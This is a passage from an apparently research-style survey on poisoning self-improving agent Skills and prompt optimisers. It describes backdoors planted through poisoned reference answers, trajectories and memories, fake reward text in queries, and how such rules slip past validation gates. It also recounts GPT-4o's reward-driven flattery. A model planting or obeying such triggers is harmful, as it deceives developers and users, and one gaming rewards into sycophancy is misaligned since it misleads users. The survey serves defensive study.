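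Retention and activation need separate tests because a rule can stay in the text without affecting the target model. Koh and colleagues read the earlier stages from the files that SkillOpt saves as it runs. A developer could do the same and might find an attempted backdoor that never reached the final Skill.

### A backdoor in a question-answering Skill

The successful attack used SearchQA, a set of questions that the target model answers briefly with the help of search-engine snippets. Koh and colleagues added a trigger to 120 of the 400 training questions and replaced their reference answers with a fixed, harmless phrase. They did not change SkillOpt or the 100 validation questions. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the target model and the optimiser. They ran the whole process three times, with a different selection of questions each time.

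All three final Skills contained the rule. Each produced the attacker's phrase on all 200 test questions when the trigger was present and on none of them when it was absent. These figures measure activation and are not comparable with the attack success rates for fake rewards.

The three rules differed in how widely they applied. The original trigger was a code word and a number in square brackets. Koh and colleagues also tried two triggers with the same word and a new number, and one in the same format with a different word:

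| Run | Original trigger | Same word, first new number | Same word, second new number | Different word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 of 200 | 106 of 200 | 131 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 2 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 3 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

A developer who tested the Skill with guessed triggers might find the backdoor from the third run but would almost certainly miss the one from the second. Reading the file is more likely to reveal a backdoor, since the final Skills were between about 630 and 1,560 words long and stated the rule in plain English. But the rules were phrased like a checking procedure, and a hurried reader could mistake them for a convention of the benchmark. In two of the three runs, the rule was in the protected part of the file, so the feature that preserves good long-term advice also protected the backdoor from later edits.

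The poisoning could not be detected from accuracy. In the first run, the poisoned Skill answered 174 of 200 clean questions correctly, compared with 156 for the Skill at the start of tuning. Only this selection of questions had a matching unpoisoned run. By SkillOpt's own test, the poisoned Skill scored 169 and the clean one 171, a difference far too small to arouse suspicion. When Koh and colleagues deleted the rule from the poisoned Skill, activation fell from 200 to 0, and the Skill still answered 174 clean questions correctly.

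The deletion test and the clean questions indicate that the behaviour depended entirely on the trigger and the rule. This counts against the objection that the optimiser merely learned an odd answer format because the attacker's phrase shared a word with the trigger. An unrelated phrase also produced a working backdoor in one run where some validation answers were false as well.

The wording of the attack mattered, though. Koh and colleagues tried three other combinations of trigger and output, with three runs each. Only one of those nine runs clearly ended with a Skill that gave the attacker's output as a rule. In most of the others, the final text mentioned the trigger but no longer gave the output. The perfect score in the main experiment came from one favourable combination, so it is a poor guide to how often an arbitrary false rule would last.

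The number of false answers did not reliably predict whether the exact rule would be promoted either. In 16 runs, the team varied the size of the training set from 50 to 400 and the poisoned share from about 5% to 30%. The rule was promoted in all eight runs with a share of 20% or more, and in four of the eight with a smaller share. Five false answers among 50 were enough in one run, while 20 among 200 failed in another. Much of this pattern could be chance because each combination was run only once, but a developer cannot assume that a handful of bad entries is harmless.

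### How false validation answers help a rule win

Koh and colleagues isolated the effect of false validation answers by fixing the training data at 100 questions, 10 of them with false answers, and varying the validation data. With clean validation answers, the optimiser repeatedly wrote candidates containing the exact rule, but none beat the current Skill. With 5, 10 or 20 false answers among the 100 validation questions, a candidate with the rule beat the current Skill, and the rule remained to the end. The experiment had only one run at each level, so it shows that false validation answers can help a rule get accepted, but not how the chance of acceptance grows with the number of false answers.

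The arithmetic of the gate explains why they help. Let v be the share of validation questions with a false answer, a the accuracy of the old Skill on the remaining questions, and b the accuracy of the new one. The old Skill has no backdoor, so it should get every poisoned question wrong. If the new one gets them all "right", the scores are

old score = a(1 − v)

new score = b(1 − v) + v

and the new Skill wins whenever

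b > a − v / (1 − v)

With 10% of the answers poisoned, v / (1 − v) is about 0.11, so a backdoored Skill could score up to about 11 percentage points lower on honest questions and still win.

Something like this seems to have happened in the run with 10 false validation answers, where the winning candidate scored 0.77 against 0.70 for the old Skill. The candidate matched all 10 false answers and got 67 of the 90 clean questions right (74%). If the old Skill matched none of the false answers, it got 70 of the clean questions right (78%). The gate worked as intended, but it probably replaced a better Skill with a worse one.

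False validation answers also lower the starting score, because a sound Skill can't match them. The first Skill scored 0.67 with clean validation answers and 0.50 with 20 false ones. A developer who had never seen the clean score would probably conclude that the questions were hard.

### The carrier effect

When every validation answer is genuine, v is zero and the new Skill must outscore the old one on honest questions. A backdoor doesn't help because the trigger never appears in those questions, so a candidate whose only change was the backdoor should tie and be rejected. In the main SearchQA experiment, however, the rule passed this clean gate in all three runs.

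The gate gives each candidate a single score, even if the candidate contains several edits. If one edit improves ordinary answers, the whole candidate passes, including any edit that contributes nothing. Koh and colleagues call this the carrier effect. To test it, they assembled Skills by hand from the starting Skill, a version of the backdoor without any wording that might affect normal answers, and a useful edit. The useful edit told the target model to work out what kind of answer the question needed and give the shortest one the evidence supported. They scored each combination ten times on 40 clean questions.

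| Contents of the Skill | Average validation score | Times it passed the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Skill | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| Starting Skill and backdoor | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| Starting Skill and useful edit | 0.3725 | 10 of 10 |
| Starting Skill, backdoor and useful edit | 0.3775 | 10 of 10 |

The useful edit raised the score of the backdoored Skill by 0.2075, or about eight of the 40 questions. Adding the backdoor to the Skill with the useful edit changed the score by 0.0050, a fifth of one question. The gain came from the useful edit, and the backdoor was accepted along with it.

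The scores are low because the team chose questions that the starting Skill answered inconsistently, so that any improvement would show clearly. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary validation set. In a second test, which used edits from an actual tuning step, the backdoored Skill's score rose from 0.1875 to 0.2325, and it passed nine times in ten instead of five.

In the table, the unchanged starting Skill passed three times in ten because the target model's answers vary from one evaluation to the next. A backdoor can therefore sometimes pass by luck, without a carrier, and a program that tests many candidates gives it many chances. Scoring each edit separately would remove the carrier, but a backdoor could still pass by luck.

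### Why the same attack failed on spreadsheets

Koh and colleagues also attacked a Skill for SpreadsheetBench, in which the target model edits a workbook according to written instructions. The false reference was a workbook with one extra entry in a particular cell, and the target model still had to complete the original task. They poisoned 20 of the 80 training tasks in each of three runs. None of the final Skills kept an exact rule, and the extra entry appeared in none of the 120 triggered tests. Three more runs with 10 of the 40 validation tasks poisoned also ended without an exact rule.

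The trigger, the extra entry and the cell address appeared together in all 144 groups of results that contained poisoned tasks, so the optimiser had the details that the backdoor needed. It left them out because SkillOpt instructs it to write general edits and not to copy task-specific values such as cell addresses and expected values. In three sampled groups, it proposed no exact rule under this instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to allow values that recurred across several workbooks, it proposed one in all three.

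Even then, the edit budget stopped most of the attacks. In two of the three runs with the changed instruction, the exact rule was still present after merging in at least seven of the eight steps, but the optimiser always ranked it too low to fit the budget. In the third run, the pool of edits was sometimes so small that the ranking was skipped. The rule entered the Skill and stayed there, producing the extra entry in 32 of 40 triggered workbooks and in none of 40 clean ones. In another run, raising the budget from two edits to three at one step also let the rule into a Skill that passed the gate.

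The ban on specific values helps a Skill generalise, and the budget keeps the tuning stable. Neither is a security feature, so a developer might relax either for good practical reasons and unknowingly make the attack easier. Both can also block legitimate rules, for example when every workbook in a company keeps its totals in the same cell.

These results do not show that complicated tasks are safe. The SearchQA runs had 40 steps, and the spreadsheet runs had only eight. The slow update, which wrote the backdoor into two of the SearchQA Skills, was switched off for spreadsheets, and the instruction against specific values was more detailed there. Any of these differences could explain the failure, and all the results come from one tuning program and one model.

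The spreadsheet tests also nearly produced a false positive. In an early round, the agent sometimes made the attacker's edit, so the backdoor appeared to work. The execution records showed that the agent had opened experiment files containing the target value. When the team repeated the tests in an isolated workspace without those files, the behaviour disappeared. Anyone who tests a Skill for backdoors needs the same isolation, or the agent may find the attacker's output in the test materials.

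### Poisoning the experience instead of the answers

An attacker may be unable to change the reference answers, but self-improving agents also learn from stored records of what they did on earlier tasks. Several studies from 2026 attack those records.

In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) submit queries that lead the agent to take an unwanted extra action and explain when it applies. The tuning program then reads the agent's own record, or trajectory, and turns the pattern into a rule. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to revise the poisoned tasks. Their method tests the tasks on a copy of the tuning program and finds the stage at which the backdoor fails.

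Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, pair worked examples that are correct but apply only in rare circumstances with warnings that doing otherwise will be disastrous. For example, someone might tell the library's assistant that borrowers must renew a rare manuscript by post, and that a careless online renewal could destroy it. If the assistant concludes that all loans must be renewed by letter, it has drawn a bad general rule from one correct example. *SkillJack* (2026), from Tencent Zhuque Lab, studies what remains after a poisoned record has become a Skill.

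| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only trajectory poisoning (Luo and colleagues) | Submit queries and read the replies | With GPT-5.5, the agent completed the task and performed the attacker's action in about 70% of triggered tests |
| Failure-aware task poisoning (Lin and colleagues) | Add up to 20 training tasks with reference answers; know the tuning method and have the other training tasks and a validation set | 79.6% average success over 12 combinations of tuning program and benchmark |
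| OEP (Wang and colleagues) | Send ordinary user messages that enter the agent's shared memory | 52% to 72% success in mathematics, medicine and tool use with GPT-4o |
| SkillJack | Influence the stored records | The backdoor outlasts deletion of the records behind it |

The percentages measure different things on different systems, so they do not rank the attacks.

Checking the answer key would catch poisoned references but miss most of these attacks. The examples in OEP are correct in their own context, and query-only poisoning leaves the reference answers unchanged. Lin and colleagues also kept the correct answers in their main test, in which the agent had to add something to its normal output. They used false answers only in a second test, which aimed to make the agent fail. In that test, the trigger caused wrong answers to 80.0% of the table questions that Kimi-K2.5 otherwise got right,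 and to 54.1% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 otherwise got right.

Other general checks gave mixed protection. Wang and colleagues had a language model screen the inputs and memories for harmful content and factual or logical errors. This cut the success rate of four older attacks on the mathematics task to below 15%, but OEP still succeeded 40.29% of the time. Luo and colleagues compared two open models with versions that had built-in safeguards. With the safeguards, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% on the smaller model but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% on the larger one.

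The amount of poisoned experience has a clearer effect. OEP had little effect when the attacker's cases were a small part of what the agent reflected on, because ordinary cases diluted them. In the main experiments of Lin and colleagues, the attacker supplied 20 tasks alongside 40 or 50 honest ones, about a third of the training data. Query-only poisoning needed a smaller share. With SkillOpt, five poisoned records in a batch of 40 gave an average success rate of 39.4%.

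However, the evidence on query-only poisoning is inconsistent. Luo and colleagues report success rates of 32% to 62% on SpreadsheetBench with SkillOpt and four other models, whereas the query-only attack that Koh and colleagues tried there never worked. The most likely reason is that Koh and colleagues used a simpler version. When Luo and colleagues tested two simplified versions of their own attack with SkillOpt, the success rates averaged 6.1% and 20.6%, compared with 45.6% for the full attack. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the full attack's success rate averaged 37.6% and ranged from 0% to 97.3% depending on the tuning program and the benchmark. That comparison includes a program named SkillOpt, which is a different tool from the one by Yang and colleagues.

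Further honest use does not reliably remove these rules. Luo and colleagues applied up to five clean updates after the attack, and its success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%. OEP still succeeded in 72% of tool-use tests after 50 ordinary queries. Deleting the poisoned records does not remove the rule in *SkillJack* either, so cleaning the data after tuning is not enough. The developer has to find and delete the rule itself, or discard the Skill and tune a new one on clean data.

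## What can be learned from feedback that may be false

A prompt optimiser usually has only its batch, unlike a developer, who can look up a doubtful reference answer elsewhere. The optimiser can't tell from the batch whether a high-scoring answer was good or someone falsified its score. More batches from the same source may not help, because they can contain the same falsification. To tell the two cases apart, the optimiser needs an assumption about how scores can go wrong, or a second source of information about the same answers.

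Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, has a formal theory of this problem. The theory only partly applies to prompt tuning, but it shows what a defence has to assume.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only

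R̂(s) = g_s(Ṙ(s))

where g_s is the corruption function for that state. If the feedback in s is honest, g_s leaves the reward as it is. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so g_s turns every true reward there into 1. The definition covers software bugs, mistaken supervisors and hijacked channels alike, because it describes only what happens to the number. In prompt tuning, one can think of each candidate prompt as a state and its average score as the observed reward.

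The measure of performance is regret, the true reward that an agent misses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Worst-case regret is the highest regret across all the worlds that are possible as far as the agent knows. If every combination of true rewards and corruption functions is possible, then for any policy (a rule for choosing actions)

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

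Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward is 1 minus its original value and the corruption function reverses the change, so the observed rewards are identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds and loses as much true reward in one as it gains in the other.

Suppose the library has two prompts with observed scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and their true scores in the mirror world are 0.1 and 0.6. Always using the first prompt loses nothing if the observed scores are accurate, but loses 0.5 per round in the mirror world. These losses are reversed for the second prompt. Choosing by coin toss each round loses 0.25 on average in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss in both.

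The theorem means that a learner has to make some assumption about the feedback. Ruling out the possibility that all the scores are reversed is already an assumption, even though hardly anyone would believe they are.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even then, an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do almost as badly as possible. They show this with a set of worlds in which good rewards are plentiful and no more than two states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, and in some of these worlds that state is corrupt. This is a reason not to expect much from TextGrad's warning that feedback may be noisy, which does not help the optimiser find the false scores.

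### A second source of feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only while it is there, so nothing contradicts an inflated reward. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about a state from elsewhere. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it ought to be standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can then learn all the true rewards, provided that it can reach every state and that, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

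- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- It can observe the reward from more than 2q states, of which at most q give false reports.

The second condition works by majority vote. With 2q + 1 reports, at least q + 1 are true, and the true ones all agree. If one source may be false, three sources are always enough to identify the true answer, while two are enough only if they agree.

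In a tuning loop, a set of answers that the developer has scored by hand could serve as a safe state. The vote corresponds to having several evaluators score the same answer, like the committees of seven judges that Maloyan and Namiot tested. But the proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. A false score inside a query breaks this assumption, because every judge that reads the query also reads the false score. If it misleads all three judges on a panel of three, q is 3 and the vote is useless. A check that reads only the answer, such as a search for borrowers' addresses, would be a better second source than two more judges of the same kind.

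### Optimising less hard

An agent without a second source can limit its losses by quantilisation. It explores, then picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, whereas an ordinary agent would pick the highest. If few of the high rewards are false, the random choice will probably land on a true one. With n states, at most q of them corrupt, and δ = 1 − √(q/n), Everitt and colleagues prove that in the long run

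average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

This limit is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, and about 0.26 if one in fifty is. The proof also requires that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. At least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a fifth must have 0.8 or more, and so on.

The team tried this on a small grid with one false tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. When the grid also had four good tiles worth 0.9 each, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, got stuck on the false tile. Its observed reward averaged 0.92 and its true reward 0.009. A quantilising agent with δ = 0.8 had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though results varied widely between runs.

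With only one good tile, the same agent's true reward was 0.05, and with δ = 0.2 it was 0.38. The gap is puzzling because empty tiles were worth 0.1, so both thresholds leave the same two tiles to choose from. Choosing between them with equal probability should earn about 0.45.

A developer could quantilise by choosing a prompt at random from those with good validation scores. This might help if chance or an attacker had inflated a few candidates' scores. It would help much less against the score tampering that Zhao and colleagues tested, where every score was false and the most dangerous prompts scored highest.

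### How losses grow with the amount of corruption

Everitt and colleagues count corrupt states, whereas research on bandits measures the total amount of falsification and how much it harms the learner's performance. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and observes only that option's reward. Choosing between K finished prompts on live traffic is a bandit problem.

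Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an adversary who can alter rewards before the learner observes them. They had in mind fake restaurant reviews and click fraud, in which a program might keep calling up an advertisement without clicking on it, to make the advertisement look unpopular. The corruption budget C limits the total change:

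Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C

Here rₜ(a) is the original reward of arm a in round t and r̃ₜ(a) is the altered one, both between 0 and 1. Raising a single reward from 0.55 to 1 uses 0.45 of the budget.

An adversary with a small budget can defeat a standard method that tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward is clearly below another's. By falsifying the early rewards, the adversary can make the method drop the best arm. The method never tries that arm again, so it can't correct the mistake.

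Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this method at different speeds. The fastest copy handles most rounds, and each slower copy handles about half as many as the one before. A copy that handles one round in C encounters about one unit of corruption on average. The slower copies are therefore more reliable, and when one of them drops an arm, the faster copies drop it too. The learner does not need to know C in advance.

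*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a simpler method with a better guarantee. The algorithm tries apparently bad arms less often but never drops one for good. It works in periods that grow longer and estimates each arm's quality only from the previous period, so the influence of early false rewards fades.

Let Δ be the gap in average true reward between the best arm and another arm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two limits on regret are roughly

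Lykouris and colleagues: Σ (KC + 1)/Δ

Gupta and colleagues: KC + Σ 1/Δ

where the sums run over every arm except the best. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 20, the first expression gives 410 and the second gives 50. In the first, corruption costs more when the arms are hard to tell apart. In the second, it adds a fixed amount.

No method can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to C. Suppose one arm always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses C/2 on average. If C is fixed, this loss per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. But if the adversary can alter a tenth of all rewards indefinitely, its budget grows with the number of rounds, and the loss per round need not shrink.

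*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists extensions of this work to related problems, including duelling bandits. In that problem, the learner compares arms in pairs, much as some judge models compare answers.

### One false score among ten

Suppose scores should lie between 0 and 1, and a batch contains nine true scores of 0.55 and one false score of 10. The mean is

(9 × 0.55 + 10) / 10 = 14.95 / 10 ≈ 1.50

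which is higher than any true score could be. The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, is still 0.55. Clipping replaces a score outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value, so the 10 becomes a 1 and the mean becomes

(9 × 0.55 + 1) / 10 = 0.595

Clipping reduces the falsification from 9.45 to 0.45. It also makes the example fit the bandit results, which assume that even the altered rewards lie between 0 and 1.

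| False scores among ten | Mean | Mean after clipping | Median | Median after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.595 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5.28 | 0.775 | 5.28 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 6.22 | 0.82 | 10 | 1 |

The median is unaffected as long as most scores are true, the same limit as in the vote among 2q + 1 sources. It fails abruptly once half the scores are false. The clipped mean has no such threshold, but every false score moves it a little.

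Clipping does not correct a false score that looks plausible. A false 0.9 would raise the mean from 0.55 to 0.585, and probably nobody would notice. The median hides unusual scores even when they are correct. If one answer in ten disclosed a borrower's address and correctly scored 0, the median would still be 0.55.

### Scores that a model reads

These calculations apply to a program that does arithmetic with the scores. A prompt optimiser reads the scores as text and may not average them. It might dismiss a 10 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a mistake, or it might treat that item as the best example in the batch and base the whole prompt on it. A corruption budget therefore does not limit how much a single false score can influence the optimiser.

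Clipping scores or taking their median cannot remove a fake reward either, because the program would apply these methods to the evaluator's scores, and the false score is in the query. They are more useful against an attacker who tampers with a minority of the real scores, and when a validation gate compares the average scores of two prompts.

A bandit also has a fixed list of arms. A prompt optimiser writes new prompts based on the feedback it receives, so a false score can affect which prompts it writes as well as which one it selects.

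The guarantees also need far more data than prompt tuning usually provides. For two arms, 500 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in the algorithm by Gupta and colleagues require about 8,000 trials of each arm in the first period alone. A whole run in Zhao and colleagues' experiments produced 500 scores. The constants were chosen to make the proof work and are probably much larger than necessary, but the theorem offers no useful guarantee for a run of that size.

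In-context reinforcement learning is a closer comparison, because a model reads a record of its past actions and rewards and chooses the next action without any change to its weights. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) alongside a population of attackers. The attackers learned to falsify rewards to make the model perform badly, while the model learned to pick the best action despite the false rewards.

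The main test had five arms and 500 steps, and the attacker could falsify the reward in 40% of the steps. The table gives each method's total regret, so lower is better.

| Method | No attack | Attacker trained against that method |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Same transformer without that training | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method | 8.7 | 94.3 |
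| Bandit method with a trimmed mean | 15.8 | 82.5 |

A trimmed mean discards a share of the highest and lowest rewards before averaging. It helped only slightly here, probably because nearly half the rewards could be false. The trained transformer did much better and lost little performance when nobody attacked it. But the trimmed mean did better against purely random falsification, with a regret of 31.8 compared with the transformer's 38.7.

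Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested attackers that adapt to the model's earlier choices. When a transformer had been trained only against simpler attackers, these raised its regret from about 23 to 88. Training against adaptive attackers lowered it to 37. However, regret without an attack rose from about 14 to 21, though the last figure varied a lot between runs.

The transformer's training supplied the assumptions that the no-free-lunch theorem makes necessary: which tasks are likely and how attackers tend to behave. It also required knowing the correct action for every training task. The model had only four layers and was trained from scratch on numerical rewards, so the experiment is no evidence of how a general language model weighs scores in a prompt. It does suggest that training on false feedback is worth trying.

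### Votes from users

Early research on poisoned human feedback usually assumed an attacker with more power than an ordinary user. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied how such feedback could plant a backdoor that unlocks harmful behaviour in general. Hillel and colleagues class this among the attacks that need privileged access to the training process. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that false ratings from the public could also bias a learned reward model, and through it the language models that developers train.

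For a defender, the most important result from Hillel and colleagues is that, across their tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They used simulated votes to teach a model false financial news, then gave it multiple-choice questions. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time without any poisoned votes, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones.

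This seems to conflict with the bandit results, in which a fixed amount of corruption matters less as honest data accumulate. But later honest rewards for a bandit arm contradict earlier false ones, whereas honest votes on recipes and holiday plans are unrelated to a false claim about the stock market. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction while ordinary feedback is mostly unrelated. To outweigh false feedback, a developer therefore needs honest feedback on the same questions, which may not exist for a rare subject or a secret trigger.

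The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False news and invented animals had no effect on open-ended answers in data sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, as the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended solutions with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

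The researchers think it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to make it accept a new fact. They describe the results with a second training method as comparable, but the figures they give are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. Commercial providers may have safeguards that the study could not test.

### Sycophancy without an attacker

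Users can also strengthen an existing tendency by accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 2025).

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes in the update "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In this early assessment, OpenAI thought that the ratings might have caused the problem in combination with other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, although each change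 had looked beneficial by itself.

As with the customer who sincerely gave a harmful answer the top rating, the users' ratings did not have to be false to cause the problem. In a simplified model, suppose flattery lowers the primary score by a and raises the user rating by b. If the ratings have weight w and the primary score has weight 1 − w, flattery increases the total reward when

w > a / (a + b)

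With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the threshold is 0.4. Training discourages flattery below this threshold and encourages it just above, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's published explanation fits this pattern, but real training combines many more signals.

Before a release, OpenAI also tests an update on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they use the model. These tests relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training, so they were not an independent source. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some human testers felt the model was slightly off, but that the company launched it because of good results from the user tests. The testers' instructions told them to concentrate on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, which may have made their doubts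 easier to dismiss.

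## Other lightweight defences and what they cost

OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update partly with the same kind of rating that may have caused the problem. A useful defence for prompt tuning must add something that the corrupted signal doesn't control, such as a second metric, a record of who supplied the data, or a person who reads the prompt. Each of these takes money or time, or makes the system less useful. The loss of usefulness is the easiest to overlook, because a system that refuses most requests looks very safe.

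### Measuring the trade-off

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, write the goal as a small optimisation problem. Their subject is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers and an attacker may have planted false ones. Applied to prompt tuning, the developer chooses the defence d that

minimises ASR(d) subject to U(d) ≥ θ

where U is utility and θ is the lowest utility the developer will accept. Without the condition, refusing every request would be the best defence.

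Tan and colleagues measure accuracy while the false documents are present. A developer should also measure it without an attack, since most tuning runs are probably honest. That takes four runs:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Normal performance | The damage an attack does |
| Defence | What the defence costs when nobody attacks | The damage that remains |

The benefit of the defence is the difference in ASR between the two runs with an attack, and the utility it loses in normal use is the difference in utility between the two runs without one. The published test of highlighting didn't include a run with the defence but no attack, so its effect on utility in normal use is unknown.

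Four single runs can still give a misleading result. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studied models that forecast events from news articles, some of which an attacker had written. Each forecaster was run twice without an attack, and for the simplest one, 12% of the forecasts crossed the 50% line by chance. The study also included a placebo of five neutral articles on the same topic. False articles pushed 74% of the eligible forecasts over the line and neutral articles pushed 30%, so the false content accounts for about 44 percentage points. In prompt tuning, the equivalent placebo would be fake scores attached to queries at random.

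### Checking the scores

The simplest defence is to require every score from the evaluator to be a single number within the permitted range. This takes a few lines of code and should not reduce utility if the range is right. It would have stopped the program in Wahi's report from filling in a 3 whenever the judge returned prose, but it does not catch plausible false scores or fake rewards.

A developer can also search the queries for text that imitates a score, but this catches only fake rewards in an expected format. It also flags legitimate queries, such as a question for the library into which a parent has copied a reading-test score. If one legitimate query in a hundred contains something similar, filtering a run of 500 removes about five of them, which hardly matters to a library but might matter to a school.

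The range rule would have missed the score tampering in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, because the harmfulness scores appear to use the same 0 to 1 scale as the helpfulness scores. A record of scores from untampered runs would probably have exposed it before the first edit. With the same starting prompt and the same kind of queries, their average score was 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.07 for harmfulness.

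The program can keep checking the evaluator during the run by mixing in control answers, whose correct scores the developer already knows. Adding two controls for every ten real answers means scoring 20% more answers. The controls reveal a swapped or broken evaluator, but not one that is wrong only about subjects they don't cover.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a broader check for future work, which is to score the answers with several independent metrics and flag large disagreements. The metrics don't need a common scale, since the program can compare how each one ranks the answers in a batch. In the tampering run, the false ranking would have put the harmful answers at the top, and a sound helpfulness score would probably have ranked at least some of them lower.

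Independent metrics are hard to get. The helpfulness and correctness ratings in those experiments come from the same reward model, so one compromised service could falsify both. Even with two separate judges, the same sentence in a query can mislead both. Comparing metrics also misses a fake reward that misleads only the optimiser, because all the evaluators then score the answers correctly. This defence requires a second evaluation of each answer, or of a sample, and someone's time to decide which metric is right when they disagree without any manipulation.

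In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) put false records into the output of an agent's tools, such as invented audit logs claiming that a harmful action had succeeded. The judge had access to what the agent had actually done, and the false records fooled it in none of ten cases. Ten cases are few, but they suggest that the second metric should check actions or results rather than rely on descriptions.

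### A fall in the score as an alarm

The optimised score was slightly lower in the main fake reward run than in the run without an attack. Zhao and colleagues propose that defenders treat such a decline as a warning sign. They did not test how well this would work, but their published averages allow a rough test.

| Run with TextGrad and GPT-4.1 | Score before tuning | Average score during tuning | Difference from the matching honest run | ΔASR |
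|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake rewards, helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Fake rewards, correctness | 0.51 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Fake rewards, 10% harmful queries | 0.54 | 0.60 | No matching run | 0.10 |
| Score tampering | 0.07 | 0.18 | Different metric | 0.48 |

The score rose above its starting value in all these runs, so an alarm triggered by a drop below that value would never have gone off. Under score tampering, this rise is expected because the optimiser is successfully raising the number it receives.

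The fall in average score is visible only by comparison with an honest run, and it was smaller in the more dangerous case. With the correctness metric, the average fell only from 0.55 to 0.54. The run with 10% harmful queries averaged 0.60 and the honest helpfulness run averaged 0.61, but they used different mixtures of queries, so comparing them doesn't show whether the attack reduced the score.

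How large a fall should trigger the alarm depends on how much the average varies between honest runs, which nobody has measured. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02. If a developer compares one new run with one honest run and accepts a false alarm 5% of the time, the threshold is

1.64 × √2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.046

This alarm would detect a true fall of 0.04 about 41% of the time and one of 0.01 about 10% of the time. Several honest runs would improve detection, but each needs trusted queries that resemble the real traffic. A developer with enough trusted queries could tune on those alone, without using customers' queries.

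This alarm is even less suited to detecting backdoors from poisoned reference answers. In the one matched comparison by Koh and colleagues, the backdoored Skill answered only two fewer of the 200 questions correctly than the clean one.

### Recording where the data came from

Provenance is a record of who supplied each item. In a tuning loop, it would link every query to an account, every score to an evaluator and every reference answer to a contributor. The developer can then exclude unknown sources, limit how many items each source contributes, and trace a suspicious edit to the batch that led to it.

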